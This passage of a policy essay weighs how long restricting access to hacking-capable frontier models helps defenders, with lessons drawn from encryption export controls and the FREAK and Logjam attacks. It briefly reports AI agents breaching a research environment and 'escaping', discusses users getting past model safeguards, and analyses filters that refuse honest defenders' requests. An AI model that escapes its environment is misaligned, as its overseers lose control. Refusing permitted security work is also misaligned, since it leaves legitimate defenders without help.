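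For malicious actors outside the leading laboratories, the most important delay is how long it takes somebody to publish a comparable open-weight model. Much of the evidence concerns Chinese companies, most of which let anyone download their best models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI.

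Other estimates, including the one in the Singapore Consensus, are similar. David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, said that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China. OpenAI described the hacking abilities of recent open-weight models as only a few months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because it sells access to a competing closed model and uses the short delay to argue that defenders should adopt AI quickly, but its estimate fits the others.

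Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If a delay of six and a half months applied to hacking, an equally capable Chinese model would have been due in the second half of October. The date could easily be months earlier or later, because the delay is an average over dozens of tests and may differ greatly between skills, and a company can decide not to publish the weights.

Probably no one had released an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview by then. Almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model of the same quality "within months". The main contrary claim comes from an opinion article in The American Conservative, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, which says that a Chinese model released in June "may" perform as well as Mythos on cybersecurity. This is weak evidence compared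 with test results. The obvious way to settle the question would be to run the leading open-weight models on the simulated company networks that Mythos Preview has already taken over.

The delay could also become longer. The same article mentions reports that the Chinese government is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing these models, criminals elsewhere would lose their most likely source of free frontier-level AI, at least until someone else released comparable models.

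### A warning measured in months

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they said they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

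The agencies' published statement gives no date for when advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available to the public. Its "months" refer to the effect of frontier models on attack and defence, which could begin while only a few companies and governments have the models. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, nevertheless reported that the agencies expected broad public availability within the year. A former intelligence official read the warning the same way in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

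The agencies' statement is compatible with limits on access that work for longer than a few months, whereas a prediction of public availability within months would have implied that the limits would soon fail. But the statement also means that organisations could face much better attacks from hostile states before any capable model becomes public.

The agencies' advice would help in either case. They told leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace software its maker no longer supports, restrict who can reach critical systems, and practise recovering from a break-in. They admitted none of this was new.

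### Ways around a limit

A limit on access can fail before an equally capable open-weight model exists, because people find ways to use the restricted model. Some get past its safeguards, at least until the developer changes its filters or closes their accounts, whereas people using an open-weight model can remove its safeguards permanently.

Other people get access through someone else. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because American export restrictions on a parent company's use of AI did not extend to its subsidiaries. *Inside the Black Market for America's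 Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who illegally sell access to top American models to customers in China.

A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a better one. For example, a company could send a million programming questions to a frontier model and train its own model to imitate the answers. It would pay for the answers but avoid much of the research behind them. OpenAI suspended accounts linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and there was speculation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model partly this way.

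Developers can try to detect distillation or make their models' answers less useful for training. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that such technical measures probably won't be enough, because distillation would remain attractive even if it became more expensive or produced worse models. In Sytsma's terms, the capability would still be worth more to many companies than it costs. Outsiders can't copy a private model's answers, so keeping a model private for a few months might work better while it lasts.

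People disagree more about controls on chips. An article in Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions. 80,000 Hours argues, in effect, that China has kept up only with American help, including American chips. Both can be right. The gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions, so comparing it before and after doesn't show how much time they gained. Leaks also make the controls look less effective than they would be with good enforcement.

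Most of these leaks involve companies that want to make a better product, and few of their employees want to carry out attacks. The leaks can still help criminals, because a company that learns from a frontier model may then publish its own model for anyone to use.

### Who got access first

Both Anthropic and OpenAI used the delay to give defenders a head start. Under trusted access, a company gives vetted defenders a capable model, or fewer restrictions on it, before other people get the same access.

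Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April, together with Mythos Preview. According to Mint's *Futile to resist?*, the project's partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in cash for groups that secure open-source software. It makes sense to start with large software companies, because a single fix from Microsoft can protect millions of customers. But this approach does little for a water utility with custom-built software that none of the partners maintains.

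The US government imposed a much blunter limit in June. Anthropic suspended access to Mythos and another model, Fable, to comply with a Department of Commerce directive, and restored it on 1 July after the department lifted the restrictions. The Atlantic Council calls the episode a brief experiment in using export controls to keep frontier models from adversaries. The government then went back to letting companies decide which customers to trust.

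OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which began in May, has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. In August, OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer hacking-related requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of high refusal rates. As in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the persuasive email, the model has no information about what the user will do next.

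OpenAI also delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after safety tests found it might have critical hacking abilities. The model began to reach customers on 3 September, less than a month after the company announced the delay. OpenAI said only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version would refuse advanced hacking requests.

The delay gave defenders a few weeks, about as long as a small utility might take to install one update. The limit on access to the model's full abilities could last longer. Its value depends on whether the safeguards in the public version keep working, and on how soon another developer releases a comparable model without such safeguards.

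Until then, most organisations have to rely on the defensive side of the programme. By September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The organisations included cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and technical help, with priority for groups such as water and electricity utilities, local governments, small banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software.

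This is a serious commitment, but 2,000 is small compared with the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems. OpenAI seems to recognise that access alone isn't enough, and is running a pilot that combines its models with training and hands-on help. Its partner is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports the cybersecurity of local governments and public utilities. The pilot fits the evidence that utilities are more likely to complete a security programme when they have a human coach.

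OpenAI wants defenders to use the subsidised access within six months, by early March 2027. If open-weight models took six and a half months to match Astra's hacking abilities, they would do so later that month. A utility approved in January might have only a few weeks to find and fix its security flaws and train its staff.

### What the American government added

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order directs the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to test models in classified settings and decide which have serious enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". It asks developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release, according to The Cipher Brief. It also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, and encourages rural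 hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use defensive AI.

The early access is voluntary, so developers can refuse it. Its benefit to everyone else depends largely on the clearinghouse. Suppose government testers use the 30 days to find 50 serious flaws in equipment that water utilities rely on. If they tell the makers on day 5 and the makers need three weeks to write fixes, the utilities might have four days to install them before the model comes out. If the testers wait until day 25, the model will be public before the fixes are ready. The government might also prefer to keep some of the flaws secret for spying, the temptation Anderson described.

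In October, OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for what it calls the "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The idea is close to Toner's adaptation buffer. OpenAI calls on governments to require AI developers, the companies that host models, those that build products on them, and their users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for investment in fixing old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and neglected maintenance. The blueprint does not offer a new service for finding flaws.

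These are sensible aims, and unlike Daybreak, legal requirements could reach organisations that never apply for help. But laws take time, and the OpenAI blueprint came out on 21 October, more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If hacking ability spreads as quickly as general ability, the time before similar models became widely available was already running out. New rules would be more likely to help against later models.

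OpenAI also has a commercial interest in everyone defending themselves with frontier AI. Mint complains that AI companies create a danger and then sell protection against it, and warns that customers could become dependent on one supplier. It suggests making the companies liable if their agents find flaws that attackers exploit before defenders can fix them. This conflict of interest gives a hospital little reason to refuse a useful tool, but it is a better reason for someone other than the seller to check how well the tool works.

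### Flaws found, flaws fixed

Tracking each flaw from discovery to a published fix, and then to the fix's installation on the computers that need it, would be a better measure of a programme than money or user numbers. Those figures don't show whether the programme has made anyone safer.

Some of these figures are available for European agencies that used OpenAI's models. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. CERT Polska, Poland's incident response team, found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they blocked the attacks it had observed.

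A larger review covered 27 software projects and used several frontier models, including some from OpenAI. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them, or about 84. This is encouraging because false alarms waste the time of maintainers, who are often volunteers.

The results show that skilled teams can use these models to find real problems and get them fixed. But they are a small selection that OpenAI chose to publicise, and they come from agencies with more expertise than most. We can't tell from them how many flaws the 2,000 approved organisations found in total or what share they fixed, and some confirmed flaws may not have been fixed.

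For the programmes as a whole, the most useful figure would be the number of serious flaws that defenders had removed from working systems by the time a comparable open-weight model appeared. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws during the buffer before that model appears, makers publish fixes for 800, and the average organisation has installed 60 percent of those fixes when the buffer ends. Then 480 of the flaws no longer threaten that organisation, and 520 still do. Raising installation from 60 to 90 percent would remove another 240. Finding 300 more flaws, with fixes published and installed at the original rates, would remove only 144, and attackers with the same model might discover the rest. In this invented case, extra money would be best spent on getting fixes installed.

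### When a limit drives people away

A badly designed limit can make matters worse. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines how people choose between channels that society can monitor, such as an AI company's own service, and those it can't. Policies change how difficult or expensive one channel is to use compared with the other. The report analyzes when such policies steer people as intended, when they achieve little, and when they backfire.

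Suppose a security tester can use a company's service for $100 a month or run an open-weight model on her own computer for $130. Both figures are again invented and include the value of her time.

| Policy | Cost of the service | Cost of the open-weight model | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new limits | $100 | $130 | The service |
| Identity checks that cost her $20 in time | $120 | $130 | The service |
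| Checks and refusals that cost her $50 in time | $150 | $130 | The open-weight model |
| The same limits, but vetted testers get fewer refusals, which saves her $40 | $110 | $130 | The service |

The stricter limits in the third row push an honest customer towards a model that nobody monitors. If many testers make the same choice, they create a larger market for open-weight models that are good at hacking, and criminals can download those models too. Trusted access, in the last row, brings the honest customer back without relaxing the limits for strangers.

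The stricter limits may force a criminal to use a weaker, open-weight model, and that could be enough to protect a well-defended bank. But the AI company also loses the chance to notice him, close his account and warn his victims. As open-weight models improve, limits on the company's service hinder him less, and this lost chance matters more.

The American Conservative's article similarly argues that if the United States refuses to sell to legitimate foreign customers, they will buy from a competitor and may not come back. This argument is strongest when the competitor's product is nearly as good. When an American model is far ahead on a dangerous skill, its makers lose fewer customers from a short delay, because nobody else can offer the same thing.

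### Controlling what stays scarce

For the longer term, Sytsma proposes paying less attention to who has the model and more to what else an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into a particular harm. Sytsma calls these other needs "pathway-specific inputs". They may remain scarce, and so governable, after the models become cheap.

Controls on physical inputs can still work when anyone can get instructions from an open-weight model, and biology is the clearest case. The model can't supply a dangerous pathogen or a working laboratory. Screening orders for synthetic DNA restricts access to one of the inputs, whichever model the customer used.

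Inspecting DNA suppliers instead of watching model owners also helps with the growing cost of enforcement. If the number of people with a capable model rises from 1,000 to a million, a government that tries to watch the owners has a thousand times as many people to watch, while one that inspects DNA suppliers has the same number of suppliers to inspect. The suppliers will receive more suspicious orders, but checking an extra order costs them far less than it costs the police to investigate an extra person.

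Even controls on inputs let more people through as more people try, unless the controls improve. Suppose 100 people with a model and bad intentions try to buy a dangerous material, and the controls stop 95 percent of them, so five succeed. If cheap AI raises the number who try to 1,000, the controls have to stop 99.5 percent to keep the number who succeed at five. An input may also stop being scarce, for instance if machines that make DNA become cheap enough for individuals to own. Governments would therefore have to keep checking which inputs still matter, and strengthen the controls before the number of attempts rises.

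Criminals who are after money often have few ways to collect it. Spammers relied on a few banks, for example, and thieves rely on money mules to move stolen funds. Banks can interrupt these payments without knowing whether AI wrote the email or found the security flaw used in the crime.

The approach is least useful against sabotage of computer systems. A hostile state that wants to stop a city's water pumps doesn't need rare materials or a way to launder money. Once it has a capable model and some skilled people, it still needs mainly a way into the water utility's computers, and the utility controls that access.

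## What safeguards cost and when they should end

Limiting access to give a water utility time to fix its computers also affects people who would never attack one. A security tester is refused help, a small firm waits for a tool its larger competitor already has, and somebody gains the power to decide who may use what. Critics also expect temporary limits to outlast the reasons for them. The American government lifted most of its controls on encryption exports in 2000, but their effects were still putting websites at risk in 2015.

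### Weak keys for foreigners

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States regulated it as a weapon, and the National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In the 1990s, banks and shops began to need encryption for the web, and the browser company Netscape invented SSL to protect card numbers sent to websites. American companies that wanted to sell such software abroad had to weaken its encryption by shortening the keys.

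In exported products, the keys that scrambled the data itself were usually 40 bits long. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in 13 days. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, has 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities, so trying them all is hopeless.

SSL also used a method called RSA to pass the data key between browser and website. An RSA public key contains a number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can work out the primes can decrypt the messages. In exported products this number could have at most 512 bits, or about 155 digits. The NSA could supposedly factor a number that size, while ordinary criminals could not.

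Netscape published an American version of its browser with strong encryption and an international version with weak encryption. The strong version was such a nuisance to obtain that most Americans ended up with the weak one too. The cryptographer Matthew Green recalls in *Attack of the week* (2015) that determined foreigners could easily evade the download checks or write strong encryption software themselves. The American company RSA Security hired foreign programmers because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

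The government relaxed the rules gradually, starting with customers it trusted. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed keys of any length for banks in certain countries, and similar exceptions followed for health care and online shops. In January 2000, the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) opened exports to almost all non-government customers. Many products still needed a technical review, but a company could generally start selling to those customers 30 days after filing a complete application, unless the bureau told it otherwise.

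### How the weak keys came back

In the 1990s, American websites had to serve some browsers with strong encryption and others with weak encryption, so at the start of each connection the browser listed the methods it supported and the website's server chose one. After 2000 there was little reason to keep the weak methods, and a later version of the standard deprecated them. However, *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) points out that mainstream software continued to support them.

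Beurdouche and colleagues tested this software by sending it messages in an order that the standard forbids. One of the flaws they found, FREAK, let an attacker bring the weak RSA keys back into use:

1. A browser asks a website for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wifi, changes the request to one for export-grade RSA.
3. The website sends a 512-bit key and signs it.
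4. The browser never asked for such a key and should reject it, but a bug makes it accept.
5. The attacker factors the key, reads what the browser sends, and can alter what the user sees.

By 2015, factoring an export-grade RSA key took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing power. Some common server software created one such key when it started and reused it until the server restarted, so an attacker who had factored the key could then break connections in progress. If 100,000 vulnerable connections used the same key, breaking each one would cost about a tenth of a cent. Green reports that as many as 36.7 percent of 14 million sites accepted export-grade RSA. The weak keys had been meant to serve the NSA's interests, and the agency's own public website was among those that accepted them.

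A second flaw, Logjam, became public about two months later. It affected Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. The computers share a prime *p* and a number *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*. The other does the same with its own secret number, *b*. Each then raises what it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

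(*gᵇ*)ᵃ mod *p* = (*gᵃ*)ᵇ mod *p*

With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, they send each other 8 and 19, and both arrive at 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 8 has to work out which power of 5 produced it. This is easy when the prime is 23 but should be practically impossible when the prime is large enough.

Export rules limited the prime used in Diffie-Hellman key exchanges to 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime, and that 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break each exchange in about 70 seconds. At that speed, breaking 1,000 exchanges would take a week and 19 hours, compared with 1,000 weeks if each exchange used a different prime.

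Modern browsers never chose the weak primes themselves. But the signed part of the server's reply didn't include the method the server had chosen, so an attacker could pass off an export-grade reply as an ordinary one. About 8.4 percent of the most popular encrypted websites were vulnerable. Browser makers responded by refusing short primes.

### What the encryption case shows

The government had relied on the NSA having far more computing power than everyone else. That gap closed, much as Toner expects to happen with any fixed AI capability, and a task once meant for an intelligence agency eventually cost $104. The law changed in 2000, but the weak keys remained on servers around the world, and nobody was clearly responsible for removing them.

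Adrian and colleagues advise against deliberately weakening cryptography. Their advice is easier to defend than Green's broader conclusion that encryption backdoors are never worth it. I don't think the evidence supports Green's conclusion, because the public doesn't know what the NSA learned from weak foreign encryption, and the attacks Green describes were demonstrations by researchers.

Unlike export controls on encryption, which left honest users with weaker security, keeping a hacking model from the public doesn't add a flaw to anyone's software. A law requiring a backdoor in every AI model would be a closer parallel. A foreign programmer could also write a strong encryption program fairly easily, while a frontier model is very expensive to build, at least at first.

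An AI company can correct a mistake in a filter on its own servers in a day, without having to persuade millions of website owners to make changes. But it can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Keeping a limit too long does harm, but a decision to lift it early may be irreversible.

### The newcomers Wikipedia lost

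Safeguards can also do harm when they work roughly as intended. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia, those who made at least five edits a month, fell almost 40 percent, from a peak of about 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 by the summer of 2013.

In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Aaron Halfaker and co-authors studied why Wikipedia was losing editors. They judged the first edits of a sample of newcomers and found that the proportion who were trying to help had been fairly stable since 2006. But volunteers and their tools were rejecting more of these newcomers' work, and those whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. Editors who used the semi-automated tools were also worse at discussing their decisions with the people whose edits they had reversed.

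We can't tell from the study how many of the missing 20,000 editors left because of quality control. Some newcomers would have given up anyway, and by 2007 there were fewer obvious articles left to write. Still, the study is good evidence that a defence against vandals can drive away the people it is supposed to protect.

The operators of ClueBot NG, a bot that reverses vandalism on Wikipedia, can choose how cautious to make it. By their figures, it catches about 55 percent of vandalism if they let it wrongly reverse 250 of every 100,000 good edits, and about 40 percent if they allow only 100. The more cautious setting is sensible on Wikipedia because somebody else will probably undo the vandalism that the bot misses. But if a safeguard misses a request for help to make a pathogen, there may be no later chance to prevent the harm.

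### The costs people argue over in AI

AI companies face the same choice when they decide which requests to refuse. If criminals send 100 out of a million requests for help with hacking, a filter that stops 95 percent of their requests and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the others would block 95 criminal requests and about 20,000 honest ones. That is roughly 210 honest requests refused for each criminal one.

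A filter that wrongly refuses about 20,000 honest requests to stop about 95 bad ones may still be worthwhile. If each wrong refusal costs an honest user $20 in time, the total is about $400,000, or $4,200 for each bad request stopped. The filter pays for itself if stopping a bad request prevents more than $4,200 of damage on average. That is plausible for attacks on hospitals, but much less so if most criminals rephrase the question and get an answer. Trusted access can reduce the cost by giving vetted defenders fewer refusals.

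The vetting may exclude small organizations, because a village water utility may not have staff who can apply for access, as a bank does. Mint warns that AI safety could exclude small companies and public bodies with tight budgets. John Strand, who owns a security firm, asks in CPO Magazine's *OpenAI* why companies that make billions from security don't offer some services free to towns that can't afford them. Giving large software makers access first doesn't solve this problem for utilities with custom-built programs. The limit on access would have to come with free access and hands-on help for those utilities.

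Other practitioners distrust the people giving the warnings. Jake Williams, of the research firm IANS, told CPO Magazine that AI companies whose own agents had escaped now had an interest in making AI-powered break-ins seem inevitable. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, saw a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in their proposals. The companies could still be right about the danger despite this conflict of interest, and the British government's tests don't depend on OpenAI's word. McFarlane recommends paying for basic measures, such as taking pump controllers off the public internet, separating networks and keeping backups, before buying any AI. A utility that did this would also depend less on any AI company.

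The harm from surveillance is harder to measure. To detect misuse, a company has to keep some record of what its customers ask, including virologists and journalists with good reasons for asking. Thieves could steal these records, and a later government could search them for other purposes. Bostrom's preventive policing is an extreme form of such surveillance. But a company needs records to close a criminal's account, as OpenAI did after the attack in Monterrey. Deleting most records after a few months would keep much of the benefit. For biology, screening DNA orders is also less intrusive than watching the owners of models.

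In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor raise the objection I find most serious. They fear that controls on AI will permanently expand government power. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, including whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every new release, or restrict where researchers can travel. Without an answer, Narayanan and Kapoor expect demands for restrictions to grow with each new model.

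Without the government, though, a private company would hold the same power to decide whom to trust. Clear procedures can limit either of them. The encryption rule of 2000 set a deadline for decisions and gave companies a right of appeal, so officials couldn't block a sale just by ignoring it. Lawmakers can also narrow what they forbid. Narayanan and Kapoor recall a 1995 bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime.

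Going without safeguards also does harm, which falls on the victims of attacks. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. This warning supports lasting limits more strongly for help with pathogens than for help with hacking.

### A rule for ending a safeguard

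Many of these costs grow the longer a safeguard lasts, so a government or company should say at the start what would end it. Here is an invented example for a limit on a model that can write working attacks:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Give water, power and hospital systems time to fix serious flaws |
| Condition | In a random sample, 90 percent of systems install important fixes within 14 days, for two quarters in a row |
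| Review date | Every six months, after which the limit lapses unless the judge renews it and publishes the reasons |
| Judge | A public body that doesn't sell AI models or collect software flaws for spying |

A safeguard's purpose has to be specific. When the Bureau of Export Administration relaxed export controls on encryption, it listed law enforcement, national security, privacy and electronic commerce among the interests it was serving. Those aims conflict, and nobody could have said when all of them had been achieved.

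If small utilities make up a tenth of the systems, the others could meet the 90 percent target in the table without any small utility installing anything. Each group should therefore have to meet its own target. The sample also has to be large enough, because a result of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 100 systems and about 2 with 1,000.

A review date does little if renewal is automatic. The Export Administration Act, the law behind American export controls, expired in August 1994, but the president kept the regulations in force under emergency powers and extended them every August for the next five years. This is why the example requires someone other than the developer to decide whether a limit should stay and to publish the reasons. A developer might lift a limit to gain customers, or keep one to hold back competitors.

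The rule also needs to allow a limit to end when it has stopped working. Suppose a limit at first prevents $50 million of damage a month and costs honest users $10 million a month. If its benefit halves every three months as open-weight models improve, it costs more than it saves after about seven months. The utilities may still be vulnerable then, so the money and attention should move to protecting them directly.

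Because published weights can't be recalled, it makes sense to lift a limit in stages. A company could admit more vetted users first, then offer the capability to everyone on its own servers, and release the weights last. FREAK suggests that somebody should also have to remove what the safeguard leaves behind, by deleting the identity records, ending any special powers and checking that this has happened. In 2015 researchers had to scan the internet to learn how many websites still accepted the weak keys.

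None of the AI laws and company policies from 2025 and 2026 discussed so far is known to contain a full rule of this kind. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, but that limit applies whether or not anyone has fixed the flaws. Glasswing and Daybreak have budgets and entry requirements, but public accounts of them include no condition for lifting the limits on everyone else. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 comes closer to setting review dates. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers, but the law has no rule for when their duties should end.

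Some safeguards shouldn't have a planned end. Screening orders for synthetic DNA will be useful for as long as someone could use the DNA to start a pandemic, and if the screening had an expiry date, a terrorist could just wait for it to pass. The screening should still be reviewed regularly to see whether it catches dangerous orders, how many honest scientists it delays, and whether a less intrusive check would work as well.
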